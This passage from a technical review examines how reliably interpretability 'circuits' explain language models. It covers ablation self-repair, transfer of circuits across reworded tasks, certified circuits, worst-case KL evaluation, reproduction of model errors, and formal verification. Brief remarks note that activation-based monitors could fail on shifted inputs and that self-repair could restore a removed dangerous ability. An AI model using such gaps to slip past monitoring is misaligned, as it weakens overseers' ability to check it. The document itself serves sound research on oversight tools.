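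Changing the replacement value, even to the best constant, doesn't stop later heads from compensating for an ablated component. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads with mean ablation, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar repair with resample ablation. Ablating several components together reveals more, as it did with the vision model's attention blocks. Measuring a component's direct contribution in an unmodified run doesn't trigger the repair.

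Repair could restore a dangerous ability that a developer had ablated, but it could also keep a refusal mechanism working after part of it fails.

### Whether deployment ever removes a component

Ordinary use never deletes a component, but people sometimes do so deliberately. Developers prune components to make a model cheaper to run, sometimes using ablation scores to choose them, and anyone with the weights of an open model can delete any component. Ablation experiments are directly relevant to these cases if the replacement value matches the component's output in the pruned model. For a deleted head, that output is usually zero, which is the replacement value interpretability researchers trust least.

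A new input can still weaken a component's signal until it has little effect. One circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average, which indicates a nested list, leads a later head to close the list with two brackets. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average. When they lengthened a nested list, the full model wrongly closed it with one bracket. The failures tracked the strength of the diluted signal, and lengthening the list caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

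No other component made up for the missing signal, although the whole network was available. Self-repair after an ablation therefore does not guarantee repair when an input causes the loss, because the same input also reaches the components that would have to compensate. The example also supports interpretability more than the scrubbing results do. This circuit came from a group of models that fell short of causal scrubbing's standard, but it still led to a correct prediction of failure on inputs outside the original task. That prediction depended on knowing that the head computes an average, which no faithfulness score would have shown.

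## Circuits tested on new versions of the same task

Rewording a prompt without changing the task is a small distribution shift that researchers can control. In a transfer test, they find a circuit on one version of the prompts and measure its faithfulness on another. A circuit that fails when only the wording changes is unlikely to stay faithful on real users' inputs, which differ from the study's prompts in many ways at once. A pass is harder to interpret because a circuit can pass for reasons that have little to do with how the model works.

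### A circuit that outperformed its model

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts where its supposed method, discarding the repeated name, should fail. The DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" in the middle, so both names occur twice, as in the prompts that Wang and colleagues had tried on the full model. The TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time, so discarding the most repeated name would wrongly give "John".

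They ran 200 prompts of each kind through GPT-2 small, then through the circuit alone, with everything outside it mean-ablated. Faithfulness here is the plain ratio between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's.

| Measure | Standard IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference, circuit alone | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
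| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model did worse on the new prompts, though it still preferred the right name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. The circuit should have failed, but it did almost as well as before on DoubleIO and slightly better on TripleIO.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to an effect of the test itself, which they call S2 Hacking (S2 is the second mention of the subject, John). In the standard prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit has connections that carry the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none that do the same for a second "Mary". On DoubleIO prompts, the mean ablation therefore removes the information that "Mary" also occurs twice, which is what makes these prompts difficult. The S-Inhibition heads then suppress only "John", and the Name Movers output "Mary".

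In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 responds to both repetitions, attending about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Two other S-Inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still gets most of these prompts right.

Nainani and colleagues then used the original method to search for new circuits on the new prompts, and found the same 26 heads in the same roles. The DoubleIO circuit needed only 10 extra connections and the TripleIO circuit 20, all carrying the extra mentions of Mary. With these, faithfulness was 0.765 for DoubleIO and 0.778 for TripleIO. The circuits no longer outperformed the model, but more than a fifth of its performance remained unexplained.

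The same heads are involved on the new prompts, but the original explanation of what they do together no longer holds. The model can't find the answer by discarding the repeated name when both names repeat, yet it usually picks the right one. Head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first, may be part of the reason. The model also does better when the indirect object comes first. Nainani and colleagues leave the full rule to future work.

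A monitor attached to the Name Movers would still track the right heads. But a developer who ran the isolated circuit to predict how the model handles extra mentions of Mary would have expected no decline in logit difference, when the model's fell by almost two thirds. A faithfulness score well above 1 on new prompts should therefore count against a circuit.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

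Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran transfer tests on a much larger scale in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt states which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. The versions differ in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive, or which item the question is about) or vocabulary (first names or labels such as "Person X").

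They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks that it could do reasonably well. For each version, EAP-IG ranked the model's connections on 600 prompts, and the top 5% became the circuit. Another 200 prompts served as the test set. To see whether the circuit from version $i$ transfers to version $j$, they compared it with the circuit found on $j$ itself:

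$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness, $C$ a circuit and $D_j$ the test prompts of version $j$. The transfer fails if this shortfall is larger than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. They tested 136 pairs of versions in both directions.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
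| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Counting by pair also makes transfer look less successful than counting each direction separately, since 172 of the 272 directions succeeded. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for different versions of one task. Sequence completion circuits always transferred, so rewording a task doesn't always prevent transfer.

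The criterion is lenient in one respect because it counts only shortfalls. The original IOI circuit would have passed easily on DoubleIO prompts, where it scored an inflated 1.285 and the circuit built for those prompts scored 0.765. Some of the successes may therefore be circuits that outperform the model instead of matching it.

The clearest failure came from entity binding in Qwen. The prompts listed eight objects in eight boxes, and the versions differed only in the position of the box that the question asked about. The circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model answered 96% to 99% of questions correctly at the first, fourth and seventh positions, the only ones for which Rai and colleagues report its accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the answers would not have noticed that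 the circuit no longer explained them.

The decline was also gradual. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of the connections found in either circuit, and those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. Transfer weakened similarly as the positions got further apart. Random error in finding the circuits would be unlikely to produce such an orderly pattern.

Many of the one-way transfers could occur because one version's mechanism includes the other's. In Llama, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also explained sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two didn't work for three. All the circuits contained the same share of the model's connections, so a difference in size can't explain why only one transferred. A researcher who can run only one search might therefore do better to use the harder version, although some one-way transfers may come from distinct mechanisms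 that partly overlap.

### One faithful circuit with two mechanisms

A researcher could try to avoid these failures by mixing all the versions into one dataset before searching for a circuit. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks that plainly need different mechanisms. The results below are for addition and entity binding in Llama.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
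|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed dataset did at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for that task. But it was mostly a combination of the two specialised circuits. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Judging by its high faithfulness alone, a researcher could easily have described it as a single mechanism. The same mistake could go unnoticed with any dataset whose prompts look alike to the researcher but which the model processes differently.

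Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples first and then searching for one circuit per group. Their method records how much each connection matters on each example and keeps the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total. It compresses these records to 20 numbers per example and groups the examples with a standard clustering algorithm, without using task or version labels.

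Clustering prompts worked well for separating whole tasks. A mixture of indirect object identification (IOI) and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 split into seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. The results were weaker for versions of the same task, even though the researchers specified the number of clusters. In all seven pairs of versions where circuits had failed in both directions, the clusters mostly separated the two versions. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits each clearly covered a different version, compared with two pairs when prompts were grouped at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

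The clusters are therefore useful as hypotheses, which is how Rai and colleagues treat them. They would help with deployment only if someone could also assign each new input to the right cluster, a problem the researchers leave open. The most worrying case would be an input that fits no cluster.

### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite problem, in which circuits looked different although the computation was the same. They varied only how common the words were. In their main task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must copy the target. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words occur in the models' training data, and a fifth sampled words from all four bands in proportion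 to their frequency.

The researchers searched for circuits in five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran three searches for each model and condition, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. They used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections and removes each one whose resample ablation barely changes the output.

Most of the variation between circuits came from the search, and word frequency added a small but statistically reliable amount. In the largest model, circuits from two searches on the same frequency band shared only 39% of their connections, while circuits from different bands shared 37%.

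Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences mattered by taking the connections common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself.

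In another test, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. The patched model should then output the first prompt's target word. All but the smallest model did so at least 94% of the time, and patches between bands worked as well as patches within a band. This test doesn't depend on the circuits, so it is better evidence that the bands use the same computation.

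The evidence that whole circuits are interchangeable is less complete. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. This is reasonable, but someone who studied only common words would still have found a circuit that missed part of what the model needs for rare ones.

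Word frequency also affected how late in the network the models' predictions settled. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78% to 90% of the way through for rare ones. A monitor that reads the answer at a fixed layer could therefore work on common words and fail on rare ones, even if the circuit is the same.

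### How a loose test hides the differences

The result depended on ablating everything except the selected connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two methods on the connections common to all five conditions. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where it made a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. Circuits could therefore pass transfer tests that use this method largely because of connections nobody selected.

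A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect one, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which one applied. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, as in the main task. The other was to look up the prompt's query word in a table memorised during training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

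Seven of the models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers used ablation to check that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. A model passed if ablating the attention heads in the last three of its four layers impaired copying but not the table, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. Six models passed, and the usual procedure then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

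So the procedure can find separate mechanisms when they don't overlap. The control doesn't show that the procedure would find partly overlapping ones in a pretrained model, such as those that entity binding seems to involve. The circuits also don't distinguish word positions, so two bands that used the same connection at different positions would look identical. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

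The main comparison gave similar results when repeated on subject-verb agreement. Band-specific connections were 94% to 99% as useful on other bands, and only one of the five models showed a reliable advantage, of 1.9 percentage points, on the band where the search had run. Circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger in this task, and the difference in transfer between rare and common words was reversed in four of the five models.

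### Why both results can be right

Both studies imply that the overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing, so researchers have to run each circuit on the other's prompts to find out. The circuits for different frequency bands in the largest Pythia model shared 37% of their connections and mostly transferred. Qwen's circuits for the first and eighth boxes shared slightly more, 41%, but the first box's circuit failed badly on the eighth box. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways and 55% for pairs that transferred one way.

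The studies also changed the task in different ways. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first changes where the answer is, and adding a third person changes how many candidates the model has to tell apart. It makes sense that changes like the last two more often require a different mechanism.

The choice of task may matter just as much. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task closely resembles sequence completion, the one task on which all of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred both ways. When Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompt's structure by removing the ten unrelated words, the circuits still transferred about as well as they did between frequency bands. Copying may use the same mechanism under almost any rewording. Varying word frequency in entity binding would help separate the two explanations,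 but neither study did this.

Variation between searches could explain some of Rai and colleagues' narrower failures, because their noise estimate covers variation in the test prompts but not between searches. It probably doesn't explain the large ones. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated a search on the same band, the new circuit had different connections but nearly the same accuracy, so a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 would be far larger than the difference they saw. However, the two studies used different search methods. Repeating the entity-binding searches would show whether search variation explains the failures.

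### What a certified circuit guarantees

If a search gives a different circuit each time the examples change, one remedy is to keep only the parts it nearly always selects. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. The procedure deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component or connection enters the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it, and is certifiably outside if more than $\tau$ of the runs exclude it. Otherwise, the procedure abstains and leaves it out.

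The guarantee follows from counting the runs that a change in the dataset can affect. If someone alters one example, only the runs that kept that example can come out differently, and these are a share $1-p$ of the total. With $r$ alterations, the share is at most $1-p^r$. A vote above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1-p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

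For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. One altered image affects 40% of the runs, so a vote of 95% can't fall below 55%. Two altered images affect up to 64% of the runs and could overturn the vote, so $r$ is 1. Altering can mean adding, removing or replacing an image. The procedure estimates the votes from a sample of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

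According to the theorem as stated, the procedure's verdict won't change either, but this is slightly too strong. The proof guarantees only that the majority vote won't change. Suppose the search selects a neuron in every run whose data doesn't include one particular image. If that image isn't in the dataset, the neuron gets every vote. If someone adds it, 40% of the runs include it and the neuron's vote drops to 60%. That is still a majority, but the procedure requires 95% and would now abstain. A certified circuit could therefore lose parts when someone reruns the procedure on an edited dataset.

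The guarantee also concerns only the examples used to find the circuit, so it does not limit how the model or the circuit behaves on a new input. For GPT-2 small, the certified number of alterations ranged from 8 to 59 in datasets of 100 prompts. Rewriting all 100 prompts in the passive voice would be 100 alterations, more than even the largest certified number. To reach 59, Anani and colleagues deleted 99% of the prompts in each run, so a typical run used about one prompt.

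Because each run uses so few prompts, a connection that matters for only half the dataset would get roughly half the votes, and the procedure would abstain. On a dataset that mixes two mechanisms, certification would therefore tend to keep the connections they share and drop the rest. Rai and colleagues' grouping, by contrast, is meant to recover each mechanism separately.

Anani and colleagues also measured how well certified circuits work on shifted data, which the theorem doesn't cover. The most striking result was on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. The full model, ResNet-101, classified 7% of them correctly, while its certified circuits classified 94% correctly. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept and leave out misleading cues.

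But each circuit belongs to one class and was tested only on images of that class. A network that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on photographs of crocodiles. Deleting the features that support other classes pushes the network toward that answer, much as the IOI test deleted the second "Mary". The circuits don't explain why the full model fails on 93% of these photographs.

The results for GPT-2 are more informative because each of its prompts has its own right answer. On prompts with added distractions, certified circuits matched or beat uncertified ones while using 2% to 80% fewer connections. On the hardest set, they scored 91%, compared with 85% for uncertified circuits and 79% for the model. Anani and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on each test set, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

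### Circuit stability as a sign of generalisation

The studies above examine whether an explanation holds across prompts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) instead examines whether the model generalises better when it uses similar circuits across prompts. Sun scores each connection by the change in performance when only that connection is ablated. The similarity between two subtasks is the correlation between their rankings of connections by this score. Circuit stability is the average similarity over pairs of subtasks, or the lowest such average if the task can be divided in several ways.

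In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B added numbers of one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. The subtasks fell into about five families with similar circuits. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with it second, although the order of the numbers can't affect a sum. The model's accuracy also depended on the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, so the difference in circuits was a correct sign of a weakness.

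A second experiment, which tested phi-1.5 on logical expressions, is harder to interpret. Adding brackets to expressions that contain only "not" leaves the answer unchanged, yet the model used different circuits with and without them. The brackets also lowered its accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also contain "and" and "or", brackets can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, but its accuracy hardly changed. Sun concludes that whether instability is bad depends on what the task requires. That seems right, but it means the measure predicts failure only when someone already knows which subtasks should use the same procedure.

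The measure also treats two circuits as different even if they carry out the same algorithm. Sun defends this by arguing that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms should generalise better. But this is a problem in practice, because the Pythia circuits differed a good deal without any matching difference in computation. Low stability is therefore a reason to run a transfer test, but it can't replace one.

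### How far these shifts are from real use

Nearly all the language prompts in these studies are short, come from templates and have one-token answers. Even the changes meant to be difficult are modest. Anani and colleagues' distractions are a clause or two about a snack, a necklace or a basketball. Rai and colleagues changed one property at a time so that they could tell what caused a failure, but a user's prompt might change the length, topic, vocabulary and layout together, and the answer might be several pages long.

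This makes the failures more informative than the successes. If a circuit stops explaining a model when a question moves from the first item in a list to the eighth, it will probably also fail in a long conversation. But a circuit that survives a change of vocabulary has passed a much easier test than it would face in deployment. Even a modest step towards realistic prompts takes a lot of compute. The main 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, and Bayat Makou and colleagues skipped circuits for prompts with two worked examples because these would have roughly doubled the compute needed for each search.

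The researchers also mostly chose prompts their models could handle. Rai and colleagues left out tasks on which a model's accuracy was too low, since a circuit is supposed to explain something the model can do. In deployment, the inputs that matter most for safety are often those on which the model does something wrong. Apart from the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, the researchers rarely looked closely at how a circuit relates to the model's mistakes.

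## Circuits tested on worst-case inputs and model errors

Faithfulness is an average, so it can hide failures on rare inputs. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in roughly 1% of ordinary IOI sentences. A rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model about 99% of the time but explain none of its mistakes.

### Measuring disagreement on one input

To find such failures, researchers need a measure that works on one input at a time. The usual faithfulness score is a poor choice. It divides by the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one, which can be close to zero on a single input, and *Query Circuits* (2025) found it unreliable for explaining single answers to general exam questions. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids the division by comparing two complete lists of next-token probabilities:

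$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t) \ln \frac{M(t)}{C(t)}.$$

Here $M(t)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $t$, and $C(t)$ is the probability that the circuit gives it. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows fastest when the circuit gives a very low probability to a token that the model gives a high one. If the model is certain of "Mary", the divergence is 0.69 when the circuit gives "Mary" a probability of 1/2, and 6.9 when the circuit gives it 1/1,000. The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it also rises if the circuit answers "them" instead of either name. It is never negative, so disagreements can't cancel out, but a low average can still include a few very large values.

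### A search for the worst cases

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made an early search for those large values by testing three published circuits. Two are from GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which completes a date range with a later year. The third is from a four-layer transformer without MLPs and completes a Python function's documentation (its docstring) by naming the next parameter.

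For each task, they took 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, and ran all one million combinations, resample-ablating everything outside the circuit. The original studies paired prompts more strictly. In the IOI task, for example, the replacement sentence had different names but the same place and object. The table gives the divergences for all combinations and for a second run with the original pairing.

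| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit did best, ranking the same year first as the model did even in its ten worst cases. The worst IOI cases often involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and the researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences but become active when the object is romantic. The dataset has only eight objects, so other objects might produce worse results.

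### How much of the failure came from the replacement

With free pairing, the ablation puts information about one scene into a sentence about another, a combination no real input would produce. The published explanation of the IOI circuit gives a reasonable justification for this. In that explanation, the place and the object play no part in finding the name, so changing them outside the circuit should do no harm.

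The docstring results suggest that this matters. Seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit output "file", which was not in the prompt it was supposed to complete. The inserted activations apparently supplied the answer, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. Five of the ten worst IOI cases also shared a single replacement sentence.

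The free-pairing figures don't fit the outputs the paper lists, either. In an IOI case with a reported divergence of 13.50, the model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the top-ranked token must have a probability of at least 1/50,257. If the model were certain of "Allison", the divergence could be at most ln 50,257, or 10.8, and the listed logits suggest a true value below 3. The worst greater-than cases have the same problem. The figures for the original pairing fit their listed outputs, so they are safer evidence.

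They still show real failures. In all ten of the worst IOI cases with the original pairing, the model preferred the right name and the circuit repeated the giver's name. Seven of the ten involved a kiss or a necklace, when chance would give two or three. The replacement sentences mentioned the same object, so a mismatched object can't be the cause. In three cases the replacement happened to contain the giver's name, which may have pushed the circuit towards it, but that doesn't explain the other seven.

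### What a sample can establish about rare inputs

The largest value in a sample is not the largest value possible, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many inputs a researcher needs to put a limit on a percentile. Suppose the aim is to find a number that the divergence stays below on 99% of inputs. The researcher draws 1,000 independent inputs, sorts their divergences from low to high, and takes the 995th instead of the 990th as a safety margin. This number is too low only if at least 995 of the 1,000 inputs happened to come from the lowest 99% of the distribution, where the researcher would expect 990. For $n$ inputs, a percentile $p$ and a margin $\varepsilon$,

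$$\Pr(\text{limit is valid}) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, p) < \lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil\big) \ge 1 - e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The exact probability in the example is 93.4%, and 1,049 inputs would raise it to 95%. Setting a limit on the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points and 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 inputs. The million pairs reuse the same prompts, so they aren't independent. The researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 independent inputs, which is cautious.

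These numbers are manageable, and a developer could use the method to support a claim about ordinary use. It provides little evidence about attacks, because even a limit on the 99.9th percentile leaves out one input in 1,000. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so it is no longer valid when the model meets a new kind of text.

### Errors that circuits don't reproduce

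In the IOI failures with the original pairing, the model was right and the circuit was wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) looks at cases where the model itself is wrong. It separately measures how often a circuit agrees with the model on prompts the model gets right and on prompts it gets wrong. A circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it gives the same wrong answer.

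GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI sentences when it had to choose between the two names. Under mean ablation, four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The four were the original 26-head circuit and those found by ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. The table shows the share of errors that each circuit reproduced.

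| IOI circuit | Size | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 heads | 15.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 11.8% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 41.7% | 51.4% | 44.0% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 11.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits reproduce far fewer, which means they tend to give the right name where the model gives the wrong one. The three automated methods all search for circuits that match the model's full output, including its mistakes, so a preference for correct answers in the search can't explain this.

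Resample ablation raised the error figures, but the circuits then matched only 91.2% to 97.8% of the correct choices. Some of the extra errors may come from a noisier circuit. Optimal ablation, which inserts the least damaging constant, brought agreement on correct choices above 99% but left the gap on errors about as wide as before.

The original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 in the mean-ablation test, so a researcher who saw only that score would have had no reason to look further. Researchers who use the score to choose between circuits can also pick the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same search method and found pairs in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on held-out behaviour.

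### Near ties and exceptions

A model's errors often have small margins, and a small difference between circuit and model can reverse any choice made by a small margin. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 IOI errors with correct answers that the model had given by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits. Among these pairs, the original circuit under mean ablation still matched 94.9% of the correct choices and 14.8% of the errors. EAP-IG's circuit matched 81.9% and 42.4%, so near ties explain part of its gap between correct choices and errors. Some gap remained for every IOI circuit under every ablation.

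The results are more mixed in newer models. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's connections reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. The closeness of the decisions explains this whole gap, because the circuit reproduced only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. On an easier set of questions, circuits in Gemma 2 2B still had gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points when correct answers and errors were equally close.

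The clearest exception is EAP-IG's circuit for the docstring task. Under mean ablation, it reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. The task has 14 possible answers, so a circuit is very unlikely to reproduce that many specific errors by chance. The model gets about 35% of these prompts wrong, so the search has many more errors to learn from than in the IOI task. But having many errors is not always enough. In one of the Gemma searches, errors made up 38.4% of the examples, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors.

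A gap can also narrow because the circuit performs worse. For the hand-built docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation shrank the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

When errors made up half the weight in an ACDC search on the IOI task, error reproduction rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct choices fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Choosing replacement activations from error prompts also helped, but adding a constant to the logit of the giver's name, which is the wrong answer, did at least as well. A circuit can therefore reproduce more errors just by being biased towards the wrong name, and researchers need to rule that out before claiming that the circuit explains the errors.

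### Restoring the omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues ruled it out for a repaired version of the original IOI circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, for those that reproduced the model's errors without spoiling correct answers, and kept 63. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong, the repaired circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct choices fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and a constant push towards the giver's name, set to lose the same number of correct choices, reproduced 20.4%.

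The repair also showed where many of the errors come from. For example, the correct next word in "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" is "Sara", but GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney". Some of the restored heads read the object, "bone", and change what the S-Inhibition heads pick up from the second "Courtney". The Name Movers then attend more to the giver and copy "Courtney". Inserting only this changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors.

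To test the object's role, the researchers replaced what the restored heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This corrected the model's answer in 107 of the 137 cases. When they also held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, which means that much of the object's influence passes through these heads. In fewer cases, five first-layer heads changed how the model represented the correct name, which made the Name Movers less likely to retrieve it.

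Two studies using different methods have now found that the object matters, as the examples with kisses and necklaces suggested, although the original explanation of the circuit gives it no role. This result also shows that the original heads were correctly identified, since the same Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads produce both the successes and most of the recovered errors. The circuit left out an input that sometimes contributes to their errors.

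The search for the repair used 463 known errors from the same sentence templates, so it doesn't show that anyone could find the missing heads before the errors appear. The repair also lowered agreement on correct choices by 0.85 points on another 5,200 sentences, more than the 0.5 points the researchers had been willing to accept.

### Proving that a circuit tracks its model

Sampling can't rule out a bad input that nobody has drawn. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace it with proof, at least for small image models. Take an image $x$ of class $k$, and consider every image $z$ that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. A circuit is input-robust if its score for class $k$ stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's score on all of these images:

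$$|f_C(z)_k - f_G(z)_k| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit and $f_G$ the full model. There are infinitely many such images, so the researchers join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, to bound the difference between the two scores. Starting from the full model, their algorithm removes one part at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

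For comparison, they ran the same algorithm but checked the bound only on the sampled images, three per circuit. They then used the verifier to test whether these circuits were also robust.

| Model | Parts | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average size, ordinary | Average size, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
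| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Most ordinary circuits therefore stopped matching their model for some inputs very close to the images used to find them, and adding a few parts fixed this. The failure rate depended on the criterion. When the circuits for digits only had to preserve the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, 73.0% of the ordinary ones passed. The proved circuits for that criterion were more than twice as large as the ordinary ones.

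Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit still works when the parts of the model outside it take any values that a given region of inputs can produce. Of the circuits they found with zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% passed this test, depending on the model and the ablation. The nearest equivalent for language models is to search for replacements that change the output, without proving that none exist. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into small pieces. They trained the pieces so that the output is preserved when an adversary chooses which of the supposedly unneeded ones to ablate, and by how much. The ablations are therefore worst-case, but the inputs are still ordinary text.

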